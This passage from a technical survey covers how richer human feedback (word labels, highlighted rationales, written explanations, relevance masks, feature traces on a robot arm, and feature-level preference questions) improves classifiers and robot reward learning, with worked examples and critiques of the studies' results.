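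Three users each labelled 100 words and then 100 documents for three two-way classification tasks. Labelling words was 3.7 times faster than labelling documents, and the resulting classifiers were one percentage point more accurate on average. For telling posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. The users also labelled many words that would have failed a strict automatic standard. These did no obvious harm, perhaps because most were moderately relevant and the 90% figure was only a soft target.

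A program grouped words that tend to occur together and offered the users the most prominent ones, so they didn't have to think of words on their own. These suggestions worked less well for judging whether film reviews were positive. A simulated user accepted only about five of the 50 suggested words, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on 20 labelled reviews. When a program that knew the correct labels chose the 50 suggestions, the classifier matched one trained on 150 labelled reviews. The time saved by labelling words therefore depends heavily on how the candidate words are found.

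### Marks that are incomplete or misread

A list of words ignores context. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the phrases in a film review that justified calling it positive or negative. They named these phrases *rationales*. For each one, the program made a copy of the review without the phrase, and it trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy. For a positive review, this requirement is

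w·x − w·v ≥ μ,

where x lists the words in the review, v lists those in the copy, w holds the classifier's weights and μ is the required gap in confidence. The program could break the requirement at a cost, so one odd highlight didn't dictate the result.

With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed, and multiplied it by about four and a half for the fourth. For someone whose time doubles, annotating 800 reviews with rationales takes as long as labeling 1,600 without them. The 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy and the 1,600 with labels alone gave 88.5%, a small difference on 200 test reviews. Highlighting phrases in only half of the 800 reviews kept most of the benefit, with 89.2% accuracy, and would take about a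 quarter less time.

Missing highlights also did little harm. Randomly deleting some of the highlights throughout the training set had about the same effect as leaving a share of the reviews unhighlighted. This is probably because the method treats a highlight as evidence and draws no conclusion from the rest of the text. A program that treated all unhighlighted text as irrelevant would lose a lot of useful information, because classifiers trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than classifiers trained on reviews with those phrases cut out. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) went on to model how a person chooses what to highlight, treating the choice as partly random.

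Highlights can also be ambiguous because they show where the evidence is but not how to interpret it. One person marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative.

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to write a sentence explaining each label. In one task, people decided whether a news sentence implied that two named people were married. A typical explanation was that the words "her husband" came within three words of the second name. Their system, BabbleLabble, used such explanations as follows:

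1. A parser turns each explanation into several candidate rules, because it can't be sure which reading is right.
2. Filters discard any candidate that gets its own example wrong, labels every sentence the same way or duplicates another rule.
3. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences. Where they disagree, the system gives more weight to rules that it estimates to be accurate from their pattern of agreement with the others.
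4. An ordinary classifier trains on these labels, and can pick up useful words that no explanation mentioned.

Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
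| Proteins that kinases (a type of enzyme) act on | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 |

Training on labels eventually gave better results than using explanations in all three tasks. This took more than 3,000 labels for married couples but only 300 for proteins. The result for couples favors explanations the most because Hancock and colleagues had first collected 500 explanations for that task to decide which phrasings the parser should handle. They didn't include these in their count of human effort.

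Parsing errors mattered very little. When the researchers replaced the parser's output with perfect readings prepared by hand, average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. Weak explanations were a more serious problem, and better parsing could not fix them. One explanation said that a couple was married because "husband" came immediately before the first name. Even when parsed correctly, this rule was correct for only 13.6% of the pairs it labelled, when about 8% of all pairs were married. In a phrase such as "her husband Tom and his brother Mark", "husband" comes immediately before the first name, but Tom is not married to Mark. A rule that looked for "husband" before the second name instead was correct 66.2% of the time.

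### Penalising inputs that should not matter

People can also tell a classifier what to ignore. This is useful against the spurious correlations described earlier. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this for neural networks with a relevance mask, here a table A with a 1 for every input that a person marks as irrelevant and a 0 for every other. Training minimises

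L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first sum penalises wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. For each input d that a person has marked, the middle sum measures how much the logarithms of these probabilities respond to a tiny change in d, and adds the square of that response to the loss. The last sum keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the middle and last sums.

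For example, suppose a two-class model gives the brightness of a marked patch a weight of 3. If the model assigns one class probability p, the response inside the brackets is 3(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9 this is −2.4, and its square adds 5.76λ₁ to the loss. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the weight to zero.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on data with planted false cues. In one set, each image showed a handwritten digit with a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares.

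For a second test, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the class. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With those measurements marked as irrelevant, removing them made almost no difference.

Only some of the examples need marks. In a set of tiny coloured images that two rules could classify equally well, marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, switched the network from the rule it learned without marks to the other. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. Marks also reduced the total number of images needed to reach 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100 when every pixel was marked as irrelevant except the four that the easier rule used. But marking only those four pixels forced the network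 to use the harder rule, which lowered its accuracy until it had enough data.

Setting λ₁ is also awkward. Engineers usually choose it by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if that data comes from the same source, it contains the same false cue, and models that use the cue score well. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and for wrong reasons are about equal. If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing.

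A network can also satisfy the penalty and still use the cue, because the penalty covers only tiny changes around the training examples. The grey squares had ten possible shades, 25 steps apart. A network's answer could stay constant near each shade but change somewhere between them, so the penalty would be zero even though the network used the shade to identify the digit. In a two-class problem, the penalty also has no effect where the model is undecided, because 3(1 − 2p) is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the weight. The recovery in test accuracy suggests that neither weakness was a serious problem with the digits. Only the test with randomised shades could establish that, because the penalty could be small whether or not the network still used the cue.

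A variant of the method needs no marks. It trains a network, identifies the inputs that network relied on most, trains another that is penalized for using them, and repeats. An expert can then choose among the resulting models. After one repetition the network no longer relied on the grey squares, but by the last repetition the networks had begun to use them again in some cases. By then the soft penalty covered so many inputs that it no longer set the squares apart.

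All these results depended on correct marks that took no effort to make, because the researchers had planted the cues themselves. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that marks are hard to specify when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people. One alternative is to label named concepts inside the model. Masked IRL applies a related penalty to robot rewards and uses a language model to turn a person's instruction into the mask. Joint angles are as hard for a robot arm's owner to mark as pixels are for an annotator, but the owner can move the arm by hand.

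## Teaching a robot a feature by moving its arm

Suppose the robot with the mug has features for tilt and height above the table but none for the laptop. It heads straight over the keyboard, and its owner pushes the arm aside. A method that considers only the listed features would treat the push as evidence about tilt or height. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had the robot stop and ask its owner to teach it the missing feature. Their method, FERL for short, has five steps:

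1. The robot checks whether its known features can explain the push.
2. If they can't, it pauses and asks the owner for traces of the missing feature.
3. A neural network learns the feature from these traces.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It goes back to the original push, uses it to set the weight, and plans a new route.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

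The check in step 1 uses β, the number in the noisily rational model that expresses how reliably a person picks good behaviour. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate it from each input in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. If a person's behaviour looks careless under every reward the robot can express, the person may well care about something that is not on the robot's list of features.

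For a push, the estimate depends on wasted effort. The program works out how the push changes the known features, and then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / [2c(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)],

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and c expresses how much people mind the effort.

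Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot's only feature is height above the table. The owner pushes with a force of 5 units, made up of 4.8 downwards and 1.4 sideways. A push of 4.8 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference in the formula is 25 − 23.04 = 1.96. If the owner is instead steering the arm around the laptop and pushes 4.8 sideways and 1.4 downwards, a push of 1.4 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. The difference is then 25 − 1.96 = 23.04, and β̂ is about a twelfth as large. With FERL, the robot asks for a new feature when β̂ falls below 0.1, a threshold the researchers set without much tuning.

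In the 2020 work, the robot could respond to a low β̂ only by discounting the input or stopping. In one example, it had a feature for distance from the table, and a person kept pushing the arm so that it would hold a mug upright. With a fixed β, the robot changed its weight on table distance and moved up and down erratically. With an estimated β, it barely changed that weight and moved smoothly, but it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

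The same idea works for full demonstrations, where the program calculates the probability of many combinations of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, for a robot with features only for efficiency, the table and the laptop. The program put most of the probability on the lowest values of β and spread it almost evenly over all possible weights. When a real person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the program still found the right weights, with a moderately high β.

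The check can fail to detect that a feature is missing from the list. If the owner moves the arm away from the laptop by pushing it straight down beside the laptop, height explains the push very well, so β̂ is high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to get worse as the list grows, because more inputs will fit some combination of features by chance. The check would detect the missing feature only after many varied inputs.

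A feature can also be on the list but receive too little attention during the demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features whose values vary unusually widely across demonstrations, and have the robot request new demonstrations that address them.

### Turning movements into a feature

To teach the laptop feature, the owner places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. The traces are most useful if they go in different directions and start at different heights. Bobu and colleagues chose not to ask the owner to score states, because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences and the network would need a great many scores.

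If the hand moves 30 centimetres and the robot records its position at every centimetre, the trace has 31 states, which was also the average in the 2022 experiments. Each state should have a higher feature value than all the later ones, so one trace gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the network φ predicts the order with

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))],

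and training minimises the ordering loss

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the value of one feature in place of the reward. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. With the two values swapped, the pair adds 1.31.

The ordering loss does nothing to connect one trace with another. The network could let one trace fall from 5 to 3 and another from 2 to 0, so that the safe end of the first would count as closer to the laptop than the start of the second. FERL therefore assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. It pairs each start with every other start and each end with every other end, and adds an equivalence loss:

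L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

This loss is smallest when the two states have the same value. The total loss is L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ balances the two terms.

Ten traces of 31 states yield 10 × 465 = 4,650 ordered pairs. They also yield 90 equivalence pairs, 45 of starts and 45 of ends. These 90 pairs would otherwise have little influence on training, so the program includes each one five times and sets λ to 10, which gives them roughly as much total weight as the ordered pairs.

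The 4,650 ordered pairs are far weaker evidence than 4,650 separate answers from a person. In each trace, the 30 pairs of neighbouring states already imply the other 435. All 465 depend on the assumption that the feature fell throughout the movement, so a single badly chosen starting point can make many of them wrong. Any other quantity that changed steadily during the movement, such as the bend of the elbow, fits all 465 pairs equally well.

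Sampling each movement more often would increase the number of ordered pairs without adding much information. The 2021 paper gives an average of 39 states per trace for what appear to be the same experiments, which would make 7,410 ordered pairs from the same ten movements. A trace in a new direction adds much more information. Bobu and colleagues point out that giving the same trace ten times would be no different from giving it once.

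For some features, a person can't easily move the arm from the highest value to the lowest in one steady movement. FERL therefore accepts optional *relative values*, percentages that mark where in the feature's range a trace starts and ends (100% and 0% by default). If the person marks a trace as starting at 30%, the program adds the missing 70% of the range to the network's value for that state before comparing it with the other starts. For a trace that ends at 30%, it subtracts 30% of the range before comparing the ends.

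### Setting the weight

To set the new feature's weight, the program uses the original push to estimate a better route. It bends the planned route smoothly in the direction of the push and compares the feature's totals for the two routes. If the planned route has a total of 1.2 for closeness to the laptop and the bent route has 0.4, the difference is −0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on closeness changes from 0 to −0.4. The program changes only this weight because earlier research found that people correct one feature at a time more easily than several.

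The 2022 paper adds an offline version for a robot that starts with no features. The owner teaches each feature with its own set of traces, then gives a few demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL estimates the weights from those demonstrations.

### Six features on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues tested feature learning on a real seven-joint arm with the six features below. Someone who knew how the algorithm worked gave 20 traces for each of the first four features and 40 for each of the last two.

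| Feature | Where it is strongest | How the traces ran |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Far above the table | From a height down to the table |
| Cup orientation | With the cup upside down | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Directly above the laptop | From its centre outwards |
| Person | Close in front of a person | Away from the person, going further in front than to the sides |
| Laptop in a new place | Directly above a laptop whose test position is not in the traces | From the centre outwards, with the laptop in several other positions |
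| Two objects | Above either object and, less strongly, between them | Outwards from an object, along the line between the two, or away from that line with a stated starting value |

They compared each learned feature's error with that of an untrained network. Four traces were enough for the height and laptop features, while the more complex features needed more. For most features, more traces reduced the error and made the results depend less on which traces the network received. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The exception was the two-object feature, which had roughly the right shape but lacked the finer detail.

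The networks had help beyond the traces. For each feature, they received either only the 27 position coordinates or only the nine numbers that describe the hand's rotation. When they received all 36 numbers, they learned spurious correlations, and the features for the person and for the laptop in a new place were much worse.

The researchers chose between positions and rotations automatically by training a network on each group with half of the traces and testing it on the other half. This picked the right group about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. They also suggested that the robot could ask the person which group matters, adding a relevance mark to the traces. Irrelevant inputs probably caused the problem with the two-object feature as well. The network learned the finer detail when it received only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects.

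### Traces compared with demonstrations

To test whether taught features lead to better rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations and the raw state. In the online tests, the robot already had a feature for cup orientation, which didn't matter for the task, and one feature that did. It lacked a third, equally important feature, which concerned the laptop, the height or the person. FERL received up to ten traces plus pushes on the arm. The IRL network received the values of the known features and up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long as the traces.

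FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than IRL's in all three tests, regardless of the amount of data. FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while IRL's did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. The researchers also had the robot plan routes between 100 pairs of start and goal positions, and FERL's routes scored better under the true reward.

One likely reason is that traces include bad states by design. A demonstration mostly passes through states the person likes, whereas every laptop trace starts in the worst place for the mug. A trace also concerns one feature, while a demonstration combines the effects of all of them. But the comparison favoured FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of a few features. FERL assumes that form, whereas the IRL network had to learn it from the data.

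In the offline tests, the robot started with no features. Across three tasks, the true reward depended on height alone, on height and the laptop, or on height, the laptop and the person. For the three-feature reward, FERL received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, or about 1,100 states, and IRL received up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states. With enough data, IRL learned the one-feature reward well, and its routes were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, FERL learned the better reward. The difference in route quality was not significant over all three tasks, but it was when the researchers excluded the one-feature task.

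### Newcomers with a mouse

All of these traces came from an expert. To see how newcomers would do, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people from their campus, 11 of them men, all aged 18 to 30 with technical backgrounds. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. They watched a video, read a manual and practised on one feature, with feedback. Each then gave ten traces for each of three features: height, the laptop and the person.

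The resulting features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was. They were not significantly worse than features experts taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but the study had too few participants to show that newcomers teach as well as experts, and the researchers expected newcomers to do somewhat worse. Most participants believed they had taught the robot successfully. Several said they knew which traces to give but found it frustrating to produce them with a mouse.

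In the online setting, where one feature was missing, FERL used the newcomers' features to learn a reward significantly closer to the true one than the IRL network's, even though that network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert gave the pushes that set FERL's weights, so none of the newcomers taught a complete reward.

In the offline setting, where the robot combined up to three features taught by novices, FERL did not significantly outperform the baseline. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the baseline had expert data from the physical robot while FERL relied on features that novices taught in a simulator. They expect a clearer benefit when people can move the arm by hand, which is plausible because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen. But the baseline had the same advantage in the online test and still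 did worse than FERL, so errors probably add up when the robot combines several noisy features.

The study also told participants which feature to teach. At home, an owner who has just pushed the arm aside would have to figure out what was wrong with its route and then find a movement that isolates the problem. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) did bring 12 people into a laboratory, but they taught features by answering questions instead of giving traces.

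### Features that are hard to trace

Relative values help when there is no steady path from high to low, but they require the owner to estimate percentages, which FERL otherwise avoids. Abrupt limits are also difficult to teach. If the mug must never cross a line on the desk, and everywhere else is equally acceptable, the true feature is 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other. A trace across the line contains many pairs of states with equal values, but the ordering loss still falls when the network separates them, so the network tends to learn a gradual slope instead of a step.

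Other aims don't correspond to any obvious movement. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to trace. People may find it easier to judge which movements feel similar, and some methods learn from these judgements. Even a concrete aim such as slowing down near objects is harder to trace than distance, because the person has to vary speed and position together.

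FERL also has no test for rejecting a badly taught feature, and such a feature can make the reward worse. The researchers suggest rerunning the confidence check with the new feature on the list, or showing the person what the robot has learned.

Some preferences concern the objects and not the robot. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one usually moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object, so the motion can't explain the change. Their method, FERRET, learns from traces of either kind.

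With a laptop alone on the table, FERL learned to avoid it from movements of the robot, as in the earlier results. With a cup beside the laptop, neither FERL nor any version of FERRET learned from such movements that only the laptop mattered. All of them learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When the traces recorded movements of the laptop instead, one version of FERRET learned a feature close to the true one. Two others based on graph networks, which represent the scene as linked objects, learned to avoid too wide an area. FERL couldn't connect the feature with the laptop at all.

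Ngui and colleagues also taught a rule that applied only when the robot was carrying an open cup. They added "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The graph networks learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed. FERL had no input that distinguished open cups from closed ones, so it learned the same feature for both.

These results come from traces that the researchers made themselves, and they have yet to run a user study. The version that worked for the cup beside the laptop also depends on a list of inputs that the designers wrote by hand, including the distance to each object, its type and whether it is open, fragile or hot. Engineers therefore still do some of the work of choosing features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents another system, which uses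 language instead of traces. When a person describes the robot's mistake, a language model writes code for the missing feature.

### From simulated objects to camera data

FERL's experiments gave the robot the exact positions of all the objects. A robot in a home usually has to rely on its cameras. A depth camera produces a *point cloud*, a set of thousands of points on the visible surfaces, and a network may need thousands of labelled examples to learn a concept such as "upright" from such data. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, reduced the number of human labels by teaching the concept in a simulator first. Their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, works as follows:

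1. The simulator generates scenes with two objects, and a person says whether the concept applies to each one.
2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator provides exactly.
3. This network labels 80,000 new simulated scenes without further human help.
4. A second network learns the concept from point clouds of those scenes, using the automatic labels.
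5. The real robot uses only the second network, so it never needs the exact measurements.

Bobu and colleagues tested nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above", "upright" and "in front of". With 500 human labels, the second network classified at least 80% of the test scenes correctly for most concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that learned directly from the labelled point clouds eventually reached about 70% for the three concepts that depend only on where the objects are. For the other six, which also depend on an object's shape and orientation, it did no better than chance.

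In a harder test, the robot had to find a new position for an object that would satisfy the concept. The method succeeded more than half the time for most concepts, while the direct approach barely exceeded 10% for several.

The choice of scenes made a big difference. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes contained on average only about eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones, since one randomly placed object is rarely above another. The program therefore mixed random scenes with scenes the current network was unsure about and slightly altered copies of examples from the rarer class.

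It also asked three questions about relevance: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. The answers let it drop irrelevant measurements, which sped up learning for all nine concepts. Answering three short questions takes much less work than providing hundreds of labels.

People could also create examples by arranging the objects themselves. The method needed only about 200 of these to reach 80% accuracy. However, an expert took about ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and two minutes to label 100 ready-made ones. At these speeds, arranging 200 scenes takes 20 minutes, twice as long as labeling 500 ready-made ones.

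Apart from these timings, the experiments used simulated answers. The first network stayed reasonably accurate when 1% to 10% of the answers were wrong at random, but its accuracy fell sharply at 25%. Bobu and colleagues caution that people may not make mistakes at random. Someone who consistently calls a tilted mug upright would teach the first network the wrong concept, which it would then apply to all 80,000 scenes.

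The researchers also tried the learned concepts on a real arm with a depth camera. The robot found good positions for objects it had not encountered in training. It sometimes failed when other things hid large parts of an object. It also sometimes placed one object where it collided with the other, because the planning step did not check for collisions.

The method can extend to other concepts only if the simulator contains the information they depend on. Positions and sizes are enough to define "near", but teaching "comfortable" would also require a model of how people react.

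## Asking people about features as well as preferences

Someone has to teach a robot any feature it lacks, but if the robot already has the feature and is only unsure how much weight to give it, asking a person may be enough. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for driving styles. They showed people two ways for a car to handle the same traffic scene and asked which was better, as in any preference comparison. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the choice.

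The car's reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including its speed and its distance from other cars. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(f) = exp(β|θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β|θᵢ ΔΦᵢ|).

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for feature f, θ_f is the feature's weight, and β represents how reliably people answer this kind of question.

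Asking the owner to name a feature can help show which one they care about when a comparison cannot. In the earlier example of a laptop surrounded by books, the owner prefers the route with distance and height totals of (3, 3) to the one with (1, 1). That choice is equally likely whether the owner cares about distance or height. With β = 1, an owner who cares only about distance names distance with probability 0.88, and one who cares only about height names it with probability 0.12. Answering "distance" therefore favours the distance reward over the height reward by about 7 to 1. The owner could provide equally strong evidence with one demonstration in a rearranged scene, but the feature question doesn't require moving the books.

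In simulations with 20 true rewards and up to 40 questions, the combined questions identified the true reward faster than comparisons alone, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. When the simulated users named features almost at random, the combined questions performed about as well as comparisons alone.

Naming features also seemed to make people better at comparing. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a β of 1.6 for comparisons on their own and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. For two trajectories half a point apart, the higher β would raise the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. One likely reason is that the program selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

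It also helped to let simulated users answer "I don't know" when several features contributed about equally. For one true reward, the probability the program assigned to nearly correct weights after 40 questions rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program also considered these answers in choosing its questions, the probability dropped to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the user to help, and they suspect that the model interacts badly with their rule for selecting questions.

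Ten students then tested the method by answering 20 questions of each kind. Across ten new traffic scenes, they chose the car trained on the combined questions 74% of the time. However, a combined question requires two answers, and choosing among seven features can add up to 2.8 bits to the one bit from the comparison. The study also did not equalize the time students spent on each kind of question.

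### What people leave unsaid

Knowing which feature decided a person's preference still leaves the learner uncertain about the other features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) learn more from each pair of options by asking for a judgement on every feature and by drawing conclusions from the features that a person doesn't mention.

Their main example is a forager choosing between mushrooms. As well as asking which mushroom is better, the program asks which has the better colour, the better size and so on. It assumes that a mushroom's reward is a sum of separate scores for its features, so an answer about colour affects only the score for colour. Training minimises

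L = (1 − α)L_examples + αL_features,

where L_examples is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for whole mushrooms, L_features adds up the same kind of loss over the individual features, and α sets the balance. A value of 0.5 worked best.

The program also uses the features the forager doesn't mention. Suppose two mushrooms are a₁ = ⟨0, 1⟩ and a₂ = ⟨10, 2⟩, where the first number is the amount of poison. The forager prefers a₁ and mentions only the poison. The program infers that the second feature made no difference, so swapping its values between the mushrooms should not change the choice. It then adds a training pair in which ⟨0, 2⟩ is preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩.

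If the two weights are θ₁ and θ₂ and there is no noise, the original choice implies that −10θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0. The weights (1, −11) satisfy this, so the choice could have come from someone who likes poison and strongly dislikes the second feature. The new pair adds the condition that −10θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0, which rules those weights out. Together, the two conditions imply that θ₁ can't be positive. For any given θ₁, the training loss on the two pairs is smallest when θ₂ is zero.

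The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of features. If a mushroom has six features and the forager mentions one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap one or more of the other five. These swaps all depend on the same assumption, so they are not independent answers, like the ordered pairs from a feature trace.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with perfect simulated answers, on mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six mattered. The full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, and comparisons alone did worst. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, presumably because the forager then rules out five features at once by not mentioning them.

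In a second task, the program had to learn someone's preferences among flights, which were described by eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. It used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, for example "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model, turned each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again beat comparisons alone on average over 20 reward functions.

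To measure the effort involved, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also judged every feature, and the third also described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 questions. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, particularly when few features mattered.

People who judged every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.02). They were also more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). People who described the important features did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these measures. This is a little puzzling, because the design had them judge features too. It would make sense if they judged only the features they mentioned.

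The result doesn't establish that describing features takes no extra effort. With 12 people in each group, a one-tailed test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The task also made the relevant features easy to identify, because the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. Someone expressing their own preferences has to work out which features decided their choice, and may get it wrong.

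### Features whose importance depends on context

An owner may not mind an empty mug passing over the laptop but want a full one to stay well away. A single weight on distance can't express this. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep one weight per feature and let the context change the feature's value. They call the results *calibrated features*, and the robot learns them in three steps:

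1. The person looks at two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. For distance from the laptop, an empty mug beside it is better than a full one in the same place. For distance from a stove that is off, every position is equally good.
2. A neural network learns to adjust the feature's value to fit these answers. Its inputs are the original value and the full state, and nobody has to tell it which parts of the state are the relevant context.
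3. For each new task, the person compares whole states, and the robot learns a weight for each adjusted feature.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tabletop tasks, in which an arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. They compared it with neural networks that had learned from comparisons for between one and 50 other tasks. Calibrated features reportedly let the robot reach the same accuracy on a new task with a tenth of the preference questions.

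That figure leaves out the questions asked beforehand. Every method received 100 of them when one feature depended on context and 300 when three features did. Suppose the robot needs five comparisons with calibrated features, and 50 with the alternative, to reach the same accuracy. With the 300 earlier questions, the totals are 305 and 350, a saving of only 13%. Over ten new tasks, they are 350 and 800. The method therefore saves a lot of effort only if the robot uses the same features in many tasks.

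With three context-dependent features and five comparisons, the learned rewards predicted 79% to 81% of simulated choices correctly, compared with 71% to 75% for the best alternative. The gap reached 15 percentage points when only one feature depended on context. But in that test, the researchers asked all 100 earlier questions about the feature that depended on context, while the alternatives had to learn the effect of context from general comparisons. The true rewards were also weighted sums of context-adjusted features, which is the form the method assumes.

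The 12-person laboratory study mentioned in connection with FERL tested whether people can answer such questions. Participants answered 100 questions about a utensil's distance from a person and 100 about the robot hand's distance from a stove. They then rated how well the adjusted features matched their wishes, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the original features to 19.4 after 25 answers and 22.3 after 50, and barely changed after that. Participants did not go on to teach a full reward.

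The participants' wishes differed considerably. Six of the 12 wanted sharper utensils to stay further from the person, while the other six described five variations. One didn't care where the spoon and spatula went but wanted the fork and knife to stay outside a certain range. For the stove, seven wanted more distance at higher heat, and each of the other five wanted something different. One asked for more distance from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". A robot whose default settings followed the majority would have been at least slightly wrong for about half of these people.

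The method can also miss special cases. In the simulation, distance from the stove stopped mattering only when the heat was exactly zero. The program drew the heat at random from a continuous range, so its questions almost never involved a stove that was off, and it didn't learn that distance didn't matter in that case. The problem did not appear in the laboratory study, where the stove had a few fixed settings.

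### Attaching reasons to comparisons

People can also give their reasons by ticking boxes. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of paths, a person chose the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

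A small neural network then learned to predict both the reward for each step and the reasons the person had ticked for the preferred path, using the same internal layer for both. The researchers also tried a smoothing penalty, which needs no human input, on large rewards and abrupt changes in reward between steps. They trained the robot on the sum of its ordinary task reward and the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2.

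| Training of the reward network | Success (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.1) | Preferred by annotators (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Success means reaching the goal without a collision. The last two columns come from three annotators who compared paths without knowing which robot produced them.

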